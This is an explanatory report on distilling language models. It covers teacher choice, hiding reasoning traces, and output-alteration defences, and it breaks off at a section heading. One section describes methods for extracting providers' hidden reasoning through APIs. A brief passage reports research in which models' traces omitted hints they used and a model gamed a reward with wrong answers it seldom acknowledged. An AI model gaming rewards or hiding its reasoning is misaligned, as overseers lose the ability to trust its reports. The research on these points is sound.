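Controlled experiments support Lambert's observation that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that R1 was a worse teacher than QwQ-32B, although R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a test drawn from Indian engineering entrance exams. Students scored 1.9 points higher on average when QwQ replaced R1 as the teacher for the programming examples, and 2.6 points higher when it did so for the maths examples.

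They also compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading commercial models, on the 1,000 questions that Muennighoff and colleagues had selected. The student trained on R1's traces scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME and 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, while the one trained on Claude's scored 40.0% and 51.5%. When they replaced R1 with Claude for the programming examples in a larger dataset, the student did slightly worse at programming. But a weaker model isn't necessarily a better teacher. Students that learned programming from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 29.0 points across the tests, compared with 44.2 for those that learned from QwQ.

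Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the same problem more systematically at Apple. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and measured each model's loss on ordinary text, where a lower loss means better prediction. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

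Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. L̃ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more text, so a large student with plenty of data ends up close to its teacher. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term of the sum and raises the second.

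In a simplified version with invented numbers, the student's loss is L_T + k/L_T, where L_T is the teacher's loss and k is 4 for a weak student and 1 for a strong one. With teachers whose losses are 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, the weak student's losses are 4.10, 4.00 and 4.17, so it does best with the middle teacher and worst with the best teacher. The strong student's losses are 2.90, 2.50 and 2.17, so it benefits from every improvement in the teacher.

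A stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how well the student can learn compared with its teacher, and not only on their relative sizes. Once they accounted for the teacher's loss, its size made no difference.

The experiments also compared distillation with ordinary training, which always caught up when given enough text and computing power. Distillation saved resources only up to a certain budget, which was higher for larger students. It also saved resources only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A company that distills a rival's model already has a teacher, since the rival has paid for it. In these experiments, distillation let a student reach a given quality sooner but did not raise the quality it could eventually reach.

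The formula doesn't directly describe distillation through an API. The students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities during their general training, whereas an API customer sees only text and usually starts from a finished base model. R1 and Claude were worse teachers than their own scores would suggest, which may be due to a capacity gap or to differences in how the models write out their reasoning.

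A provider gains limited protection from withholding its best model while selling a weaker one, because the weaker model may be the better teacher for a small student model. Access to the strongest model matters more to rivals whose own models are nearly as good.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's text can also pass on traits that the text never mentions, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and then fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. The student's responses sometimes show a fondness for cats too, even when the prompt doesn't ask for its favourite animal.

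Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group later found it in one of Google's small Gemma models. It appears mainly when the teacher and the student share a base model. A possible explanation is that training on a near-copy's output moves the student's weights towards the copy's, which also transfers the trait. Training a model with unrelated weights on the same output would not have this effect.

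The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If this is right, a company that trains all of a student's weights might not see the effect even if the student and teacher share a base model. The experiments on OpenAI's models can't easily settle the question, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

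Subliminal learning does little to help a company copy a rival's model. The two companies normally have different base models, so the student should learn only what the text contains. A distiller could not obtain Claude's skill at programming by collecting its poems. The distiller also has less reason to fear hidden traits, although its model will still pick up visible habits, including the teacher's name for itself if that appears in the data. The main exception is when the rival built the teacher on the same open-weight base model as the student. Hidden traits are a greater concern for companies that distill their own models, because the teacher and student are often closely related.

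### Which capabilities transfer cheaply

Style, format and tone transfer most easily. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models also picked up some of ChatGPT's safety behaviour. Training on more ChatGPT text made the models' output less toxic, because they learned to refuse requests the way ChatGPT does. OpenAI had deliberately developed this behaviour, and the student models learned it from conversations that were free to download. There is little reason to doubt that style transfers, because the measurements are clear and the effect is large.

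Reasoning on problems with checkable answers also transfers cheaply if the student has a good base model and the distiller has full traces. Three projects found large gains. Guha and colleagues removed training questions that closely resembled test questions, and confirmed their gains on tests they had set aside until the end. The exact size of the gains is less certain because the AIME has few questions and most of the students came from one family of base models.

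Broad knowledge does not seem to transfer from a small dataset. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes mainly from a 2023 study of models that are now very old and from one later test on which all the scores were low. Gudibande and colleagues thought that broadly matching ChatGPT would take a dataset closer in size to the one used for general training, but they did not try to build one.

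Long agent tasks, such as repairing a large piece of software, matter most commercially but are the hardest to judge from these experiments, most of which tested single answers to self-contained problems. The Xiaomi experiment did transfer skill at software repair, but the teacher was a specialist built from the same starting model as the student, and it gave the student its probabilities. A student of a commercial model would have only the text of the teacher's runs, with few examples of how to recover from the kinds of mistakes the student makes.

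People also disagree about how much the student then gains from reinforcement learning. A developer at the AI company Zyphra argues on the blog beren that distilled traces only give a model its start and that the real leaps in capability come from reinforcement learning. Lambert likewise thinks distillation now accounts for less of a model's final performance than it did before companies scaled up reinforcement learning.

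The published scores for small models are more mixed. Guha and colleagues compared their student with two models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight model. DeepSeek's model averaged 42.9 over 12 tests, and the better of the two models made from it averaged 52.9. Their student, which was only fine-tuned on better data, averaged 55.3. The comparison is not exact because the student started from a different version of Qwen2.5, but at this size fine-tuning on a good set of traces worked about as well as reinforcement learning.

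That may not be true of the largest models. The students tested in this section all have at most 32 billion weights, and their teachers date from 2025 or earlier. A company close to the frontier has a much stronger student, which should be able to learn more from a strong teacher, according to Busbridge and colleagues' formula. Such a student also has fewer abilities left that a few thousand examples could bring out.

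## Hiding the model's reasoning

In the controlled experiments, training on full reasoning traces produced the largest gains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hide these traces from their customers. The Frontier Model Forum considers distillation from reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

### One problem in three forms

The table shows three versions of a response to the earlier question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary is based on a sample in Anthropic's documentation, and the full trace is made up.

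| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | The greatest common divisor is 21. |
| Summary | Euclidean algorithm: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21. |
| Full trace | Divide and keep the remainders. 2 × 462 is 924, which leaves 157. 462 is 2 × 157 + 148, 157 is 148 + 9, 148 is 16 × 9 + 4, and 9 is 2 × 4 + 1, so the answer would be 1. But the digits of 1071 add up to 9 and those of 462 to 12, so 3 divides both numbers and 1 can't be right. Go back. 1071 − 924 is 147, not 157. Then 462 is 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 is 7 × 21. The answer is 21. |

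A student trained only on the answer learns to write "21" straight after the question, which won't help it with the next pair of numbers. A student trained on the summary learns the method, but only the trace contains the slip in the subtraction, the check that exposed it and the decision to go back. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes traces as an especially rich training signal because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer. Learning to write out its steps also helps the student solve new problems, because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token and writing more tokens lets it do more calculation before it answers.

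Real summaries can contain much less than the one in the table. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has to find the number k that makes two vectors parallel. The summary contains a plan to compute the vectors, set up a proportion and solve the equations, but none of the working. The final answer includes the algebra leading to k = −1/3, so in this case a distiller would learn more from the answer than from the summary.

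### From visible reasoning to summaries

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning when it released that model in January 2025. According to Interconnects, OpenAI then accused DeepSeek of jailbreaking its API to obtain the hidden reasoning. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning, which let Muennighoff and colleagues collect their examples, but soon hid it. Lambert thinks the likely reason was fear of distillation.

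Anthropic also showed its models' reasoning at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's customer documentation, *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). On Opus 4.7 and newer models, Anthropic's API leaves out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. If a customer asks one of the newest models to write its internal reasoning into the answer, the API may refuse and label the request "reasoning_extraction".

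OpenAI's users normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and the model's interactions with tools, according to the company's November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Google's API offers summaries and encrypted signatures, as described earlier.

### Encrypted blocks held by the customer

A provider can't discard the reasoning it hides, because the model still needs it to continue a task. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a customer asks Claude to find out why a login test fails after an hour. Claude reasons about the problem, requests a file and stops until the customer's computer sends it. When Claude resumes, it needs its earlier reasoning, which includes the reason for requesting the file.

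Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that sending the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning means the provider doesn't have to store it on its own servers. In the login example, the customer's software receives an encrypted block, a short progress note about a login token that the code never refreshes, and a readable command to edit a file. It returns all three unchanged with the result of the edit. Anthropic's servers check that Claude produced the block before the model continues from it.

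Encryption stops the customer from reading the reasoning block, but the model still has to read it. So the provider also has to stop the model from repeating its reasoning to the customer, which is harder to guarantee than encryption.

### How much a student loses without the traces

Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse a student model performs when the teacher's reasoning is hidden. They used R1 as a stand-in for a commercial model because its reasoning traces are public, so they could train a student with and without them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's responses to 10,000 problems and varied only how much of each response the student saw. R1 doesn't summarize its reasoning, so another model wrote summaries in the style of GPT-5.4 mini's.

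They also tried to rebuild the missing traces. They trained a separate model on the output of a small open-weight model (1.5 billion weights) to write a long trace from a question and an answer, with or without a summary, and then applied it to R1's answers. The table gives the student's scores on competition maths (MATH500), Indian engineering entrance exams (JEEBench) and short programs (LiveCodeBench).

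| Training text | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student as it was) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 66.4 | 29.7 | 26.2 |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| R1's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

Training on R1's answers made this student worse on every test, even with summaries added, so hiding the traces defeated the most obvious way of copying R1. On JEEBench, the real traces raised the student's score by 15.4 points. Rebuilt traces raised it by 8.0 points, but by only 1.4 when they were rebuilt without summaries. A provider that returns summaries therefore gives a distiller useful material, even though the summaries did little good as training text on their own. A Llama student, however, did as well on JEEBench with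 rebuilt traces (24.2) as with real ones (23.8).

When the rebuilding model had been trained on R1's own traces, models trained on the rebuilt traces sometimes did better than models trained on the real ones. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the rebuilt traces leave out R1's dead ends. The rebuilt traces were nearly as long as R1's, and the published example, on the vector problem, still includes checking, so they probably lack wasted effort more than checking. That would reconcile the result with Guha and colleagues' finding that traces became nearly useless without the passages of doubt and rechecking.

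In a test on a real commercial model, rebuilt traces were no better for training a student than traces that were already public. Zhang and colleagues bought 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini for 173 dollars and rebuilt traces from them. When the rebuilding skill came from the small open-weight model, the student scored 31.6 on JEEBench, 3.3 points more than with no training. When it came from R1, the student scored 43.7, but so did a student trained directly on R1's public traces, so a distiller could have had the same gain without sending OpenAI any requests. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on this test, and Zhang and colleagues expect rebuilding to help most when the commercial model is much stronger than anything the distiller can run.

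Hiding traces gains a provider less than it might, mainly because open-weight reasoning models supply full traces to anyone. The public collection from which Zhang and colleagues drew their problems contains about 114,000 examples with traces from R1. A provider can therefore only deny rivals the reasoning that its model does better than the best open-weight model. That may be a lot for the strongest models on the hardest tasks, but it is probably very little for school and competition maths.

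OpenAI ran its own comparison with a stronger kind of student, fine-tuning two copies of the same model on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work and then training both with reinforcement learning. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other saw what users normally see. After fine-tuning, the copy with the traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After reinforcement learning, it did better only when both copies could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

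OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The finding at the largest budget fits that conclusion, but a distiller with good reinforcement learning can still make up much of what it loses when the reasoning is hidden. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its protections matter, so its evidence of their limits deserves some weight.

### What providers changed in 2026

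In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden traces through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had warned the providers first, and Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks stopped working afterwards.

Anthropic has since restricted where an encrypted block can be used. *Preserved thinking*, a page on Anthropic's support site, explains that the API now checks whether a block is sent back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer chooses, removes the block and lets the model continue without that reasoning. Anthropic describes editing earlier parts of a conversation as a common technique in distillation campaigns.

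The check began with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw most of the abuse in new accounts. It covers only those accounts on four models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but covers every account on the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic also restricted which models can read one another's reasoning blocks. For example, Fable 5.1 can read a block from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read one from Fable 5.1. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read blocks that either of them created. This keeps the reasoning of the most advanced models away from less capable ones with weaker safeguards. On Sonnet 5.5 and three other models, a block works only in the account that created it or a linked one, so a distiller whose account Anthropic has banned can't easily continue saved conversations from a new account.

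On 12 October Anthropic said that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company credits these restrictions, new classifiers that recognise extraction attempts, and faster account bans. The French site KultureGeek, in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, notes that Anthropic measured this itself, on its own platform, so the figure doesn't show whether distillers moved to other providers. The remaining traces may still be enough to be useful. A distiller who used to get 100,000 would still get between 1,000 and 10,000, and Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000, although they chose theirs from 59,000.

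OpenAI made similar changes in its GPT-6.2 models in November. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it. Older models can also no longer read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI tested the protections internally with automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario. An outside attacker may still find a method that OpenAI did not try.

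Both companies' changes protect only the raw traces. Customers still receive answers, tool calls and, on request, summaries. Zhang and colleagues needed nothing more to rebuild traces.

### The cost to users and researchers

Hiding a model's reasoning also creates work for developers who have no interest in distillation. Software often edits a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as shortening it or removing an old reminder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers warns that an agent which rewrites its main instructions with each request, perhaps to update the time, invalidates all the reasoning so far. Anthropic offers alternatives to most of these edits, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them.

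Customers also can't see how the model reached its answer. The summary in the divisor example doesn't show that the model first arrived at 1, and a doctor or an accountant might well want to know that a model had nearly settled on a different answer. *Did I catch Claude cheating*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes building a system in which one model evaluates another's reasoning. The results were worse the harder that reasoning was to obtain. Encrypted reasoning can also contain private information that a customer can't see before sharing a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges this and gives it as a reason for tying blocks to accounts.

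Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for researchers and outside auditors to study. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models' output disclosed their use of hints that researchers had added to test questions. It left out OpenAI's o1 and o3 because OpenAI had designed their reasoning to be less transparent, according to Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short*.

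Providers reply that customers still get what they need. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, and OpenAI says it trains its models to keep explaining their answers while refusing to reveal the raw reasoning. Both companies also argue that hiding the reasoning is a safety measure, because a distilled model can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. That argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for maths and everyday programming, which make up much of what distillers could learn from.

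Anthropic's 2025 study suggests that a full trace is a less reliable record of a model's reasoning than it appears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints it had used in only 25% of cases, and R1's did in 39%. In another experiment, a model learned to pick wrong answers that earned it points, but its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. However, the researchers could find these omissions only because they had the full traces. An outside team can still repeat the study on R1, but not on Anthropic's current models through the API.

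## Changing outputs so that they make poor training data

Even if a provider hides a model's reasoning, customers still see its answers, code and tool calls, and a distiller can train on all of them. Some researchers try to change this text so that it stays useful to the person who asked but harms a student model trained on it. Most papers call this anti-distillation, although "output alteration" describes it better.

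An altered response to the earlier divisor question would still end in 21. The idea relies on readers and student models needing different things from the text. A reader wants one answer and can fill in a skipped step, while a student model has to learn the method from thousands of responses. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) argues that these needs mostly coincide. Customers pay for the same mapping from prompts to responses that a student model learns, so a change that makes it less useful to one will usually make it less useful to the other.

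### The student's loss and the user's loss

Jiang measures a defence with two ratios. Distillation effectiveness (DE) compares a student trained on altered responses with one trained on the originals. If S is the score on a benchmark b, then

DE_b = S_b(student trained on altered responses) / S_b(student trained on original responses)

A DE of 1 means that the defence did nothing, and the student's loss is 1 − DE. Distillation cost (DC) is the honest user's loss:

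DC_b = 1 − S_b(teacher's altered responses) / S_b(teacher's original responses)

Suppose a defence lowers the student's score from 60% to 30% and the teacher's from 90% to 81%. DE is then 0.5 and DC is 0.1, so the student loses half its score and the teacher, which users rely on, loses a tenth. A provider wants both DE and DC to be low.

Both DC and DE can mislead. On a maths test, DC counts only whether the final answer is right, so it can be zero even if the customer can no longer follow the working. DE ignores how good the student was before training. A distiller that tests its student and finds it has got worse can discard the text and keep the original student. Against such a distiller, a defence can at most prevent the student from improving.

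### Steering the teacher's choice of tokens

Savani, Trockman and colleagues' antidistillation sampling (2025) changes which tokens the teacher picks as it writes. The provider cannot see the distiller's model, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student. It calculates what change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at a task. It then compares two copies of the proxy, one with its weights shifted slightly in that direction and one with them shifted the opposite way. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the better copy does, training on that token would tend to make a student worse at the task.

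Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, describe the method in words. In symbols, the teacher gives each possible next token v the score

s(v) = log p(v)/τ + λ × [log q₊(v) − log q₋(v)] / 2η

and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(s(v)). Here p is the teacher's own probability and τ is the temperature. The worse and better copies of the proxy give the token probabilities q₊ and q₋, and η is the size of the change to their weights. The strength parameter λ sets how far the teacher departs from its normal choices, and at λ = 0 it samples as usual.

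The divisor example shows how the extra term can make answers less accurate for users. The teacher gave "21" a probability of 0.98 and "7", a wrong answer, a probability of 0.015. If the extra term adds 1.5 to the score of "7" and nothing to the others, the probability of "7" rises to about 0.06. A long solution has many points where the teacher can go wrong in this way.

Libon and colleagues report that the student's accuracy fell by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20% at settings that left the teacher with at least 70% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) reran the method in *Answer-then-Edit* and found a similar trade-off. They also found odd tokens and broken grammar in the text it produced, and a ChatGPT model rated its naturalness 27 to 47% lower than that of the originals. Few customers would pay for a model that makes more mistakes and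 writes badly.

A related method, defensive output generation (DOGe, 2025), fine-tunes the teacher's final layer to keep its answers correct while moving its token probabilities as far as possible from a proxy student's. Other groups disagree about its effects. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's text stayed natural but that a student lost only about 4 points on GSM8K. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) instead reports long runs of repeated phrases and a naturalness score of 2.0 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the original text. The two groups may have used different settings, but neither result is encouraging. The provider also has to retrain the model to change the strength of the defence.

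### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

Ma and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, let the teacher solve the problem normally and then had another model rewrite its reasoning. Simply asking the rewriter to make the text unhelpful for distillation already worked. An automatic search found a better instruction by testing candidates on three proxy students, and the winner asked for dense, obscure technical prose. (The same approach can plant a watermark that survives into a student.)

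Li and colleagues' method also edits the finished response, but in three stages. A small model removes the procedural detail from the reasoning, leaving an outline of its main steps. A program then merges neighbouring steps, and the teacher turns the result back into formal prose. The original answer follows unchanged, so the teacher's accuracy cannot fall.

The table gives GSM8K scores for the four methods, before and after the change. All use the same teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The figures for antidistillation sampling and DOGe come from reruns by Li and colleagues.

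| Method | Teacher | Student: Llama-3.2-3B | Student: Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 90.7 → 71.7 | 66.3 → 28.4 | 74.2 → 38.9 |
| DOGe | 90.7 → 91.8 | 66.3 → 61.9 | 74.2 → 72.8 |
| Rewriting (Ma and colleagues) | 88.8 → 91.6 | 57.7 → 8.6 | 74.9 → 13.6 |
| Outline and editing (Li and colleagues) | 90.7 → 90.7 | 66.3 → 19.0 | 74.2 → 11.2 |

The rewritten and edited traces harmed students far more, with no measured loss in the teacher's accuracy. Ma and colleagues' teacher improved, but only because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was much larger and corrected the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, but rewriting still works without one, though less well. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, the teacher's score hardly changed (93.5 to 93.3) and the Llama student's fell from 54.5 to 19.9. With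 the 7-billion-weight model in both roles, the student's score fell from 57.7 to 30.2.

The claim that users lose nothing is much less well supported. Li and colleagues report that naturalness fell by at most 6.2%, and Ma and colleagues report that readability fell from 3.96 to 3.73 out of 5, but language models did the judging in both studies. Ma and colleagues' best instruction is to write text that a non-specialist will find unclear, and Li and colleagues' editing suppresses intermediate steps. A pupil learning the method or an engineer checking a calculation would probably notice a bigger difference than the judges did. Editing also roughly doubles the processing time for each response.

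### Changing the token probabilities

Fang and colleagues protect the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text. They multiply the raw scores for all tokens by a learned matrix before releasing them. They train the matrix to keep the correct next token likely and to make a student's weights move in a different direction from the one the original scores would produce. By the end of training, the two directions were about 102 degrees apart, so learning from the altered scores was slightly harmful to a student.

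The effects were modest. On the MATH-500 competition problems, the teacher's score fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. A student with 3 billion weights scored 50.8% when trained with the original probabilities and 44.0% when trained with the altered ones. It scored 49.4% when trained on the correct solutions alone, so a distiller who had those solutions would do better to ignore the altered probabilities. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, most students lost only one to three points.

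This defence suits a provider that releases full token probabilities, perhaps because its customers use them to measure the model's confidence. The leading APIs return few or no token probabilities, and withholding them is simpler than altering them.

### Nine defences on one pair of models

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang compared nine simpler defences under the same conditions. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 maths, 3,000 programming and 4,000 open-ended). Jiang applied each defence to the saved answers, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each altered set and another copy on the original answers.

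Three of the defences used another model to paraphrase the answers lightly, moderately or heavily. Three poisoned the data by replacing 5, 15 or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. One removed the reasoning and left only the final answer or code, and two cut responses off after 512 or 1,024 tokens. The tests were MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems) and MT-Bench (80 conversational questions, which a language model marks out of 10). The last two columns give the losses averaged over all three tests.

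| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Student's loss | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | −1.2% | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 3.8% | 5.2% |
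| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 18.9% | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Seven of the nine defences did more harm to users than to the student model. Heavy paraphrasing lowered the teacher's programming score by nearly 12% because the paraphraser broke working code, yet students trained on the paraphrased answers did about as well as before. When 30% of answers were wrong, the teacher's maths score fell by 23.5% for users, while the student's fell by 1.8%. Poisoning mainly lowered the student's scores for conversation, where a distiller has no simple way to check answers.

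Removing the reasoning was the only change that had a large effect, and only on maths, where the student model's score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Programming was unaffected. Jiang suggests that code contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the solution from the program alone. This is a problem for providers, because programming is one of the main things they sell and they can't withhold working code from customers.

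Removing the reasoning cut the teacher's own score on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%, a surprisingly large loss for the user. A provider that lets the model work through a problem and then deletes the working should still return the same answer. A fall this large suggests that the deletion often damaged the answer too, in which case the student was also learning from many bad answers. Jiang had also switched off the teacher's separate reasoning, so this defence deleted the worked solution that a customer would normally read. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much users lose when a provider hides a separate reasoning trace, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

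The other eight results have a bigger problem: the student model probably learned no maths from its teacher, so the defences had no gain to remove. Jiang's student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after training on unaltered answers. The same model scored 71.2% before any training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on hidden traces, though the test conditions may differ. With 500 questions, differences of 2 or 3 points may also be chance. *DistillGuard* is better evidence that these defences inconvenience users than that they fail against a distiller whose student can learn from the teacher.

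### Why rewriting succeeded and paraphrasing failed

Ma and colleagues' rewriting lowered a student model's score by up to 61 points, while Jiang's paraphrasing, which sounds like the same method, had almost no effect. Jiang's explanation is that a paraphrase keeps the content of a correct answer, and the student learns from that content. But Ma and colleagues say their rewriting also preserves meaning, so Jiang's explanation needs evidence that the rewriting removed something else.

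Some of that evidence comes from their own tests. When they asked the teacher to solve problems in obscure technical prose from the start, students learned almost as much as from normal solutions. Difficult language alone was therefore not enough to make the solutions poor training data, and a separate model had to rewrite them after they were finished. A likely reason is that a model solving a problem has to write out its steps to reach the right answer, whereas a model rewriting a solution already has the answer and can skip them.

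Li and colleagues' results support this. Their Llama student scored 66.3 on GSM8K when trained on the original traces and 44.3 when trained on only a plainly worded outline of each solution. Rewriting the outline in dense prose reduced the score to 24.5, and merging steps reduced it to 19.0. Removing detail lowered the score a lot by itself, and difficult wording lowered it further once the detail was gone.

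Ma and colleagues also trained students on final answers alone. Their Qwen student did only a little better with rewritten traces than with answers alone, scoring 13.6 on GSM8K compared with 6.1. With the original traces, it scored 74.9.

The training differed as well. Ma and colleagues' main students were smaller than Jiang's and had not already learned to follow instructions. Ma and colleagues also used a learning rate two and a half times as high as Jiang's. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, so bad text could do more damage at the higher rate. But they found large losses in two more capable students, so the choice of student is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training one student on both kinds of text would help settle the question.

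If rewritten reasoning traces make poor training data mainly because they leave out steps, then rewriting is closer to hiding the reasoning than to disguising it, and the customer loses the same steps as the student model. Rewriting also adds little protection for a provider that already hides the trace and returns a summary. Such a provider mostly still has to protect finished answers, code and tool calls, which none of the successful experiments altered.

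### Distillers who clean their data or ask again

Most of these studies assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without first stating what the distiller can do. They propose specifying three things:

- The query budget is the total number of requests the distiller can make.
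- The data budget is the number of different prompts it has.
- The interface profile covers what the API lets it send, what the provider does to the response, and what comes back.

The query budget can exceed the data budget, because a distiller can repeat a question instead of creating a new one. Neither budget includes the distiller's own computing, because the provider can't restrict it.

In one test of antidistillation sampling, the distiller had 5,231 school maths problems, the same number as in the original evaluation. The teacher's altered outputs often contained repeated passages. Deleting these before training required no extra requests and recovered much of the student accuracy that the defence was meant to remove. At every setting of the defence that kept the teacher's accuracy above 70%, training on the cleaned text improved the student.

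Repeating questions that the teacher had got wrong helped the distiller further. When it could make twice as many requests as there were problems, the student did almost as well at the defence's three weakest settings as it would have without the defence.

Libon and colleagues justify the larger budget by arguing that a distiller would retry failed requests, just as honest customers must when a defence makes the teacher give more wrong answers. If every attempt had a 70% chance of success, a user would need 1.4 attempts on average, so a distiller with 5,231 problems could reasonably make about 7,500 requests. A stronger defence makes users retry more often and so justifies an even larger budget. With budgets set this way, students recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

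The defence was weaker when the API let customers supply the beginning of the model's response, as some do. Supplying a single token this way raised the student's score by about 5 points and, with enough requests, almost cancelled the defence at every setting tested in this range. DeepSeek's API has this feature, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These results fairly convincingly refute the original claim for antidistillation sampling. Repeating only the failed questions requires an answer key, though, which a distiller collecting legal advice or essays wouldn't have. Deleting repeated passages doesn't require a key and works on any subject.

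A distiller can also give more weight to the traces that seem most useful. Allouah and colleagues (2026) treat distillation as a game in which the student sets these weights by estimating how much it can learn from each trace. Libon and colleagues report that existing defences are much less effective against such a student than they appear in the usual tests.

Rewriting may be harder to defeat, because asking again would only produce another condensed solution. Ma and colleagues tried paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training and giving more weight to the most informative steps. Both made the student worse, but neither restores missing steps. Zhang and colleagues' method would be a much harder test of rewriting. It rebuilt usable traces from answers and summaries alone, and a rewritten trace probably contains at least as much information as a summary.

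### Altering responses without telling the customer

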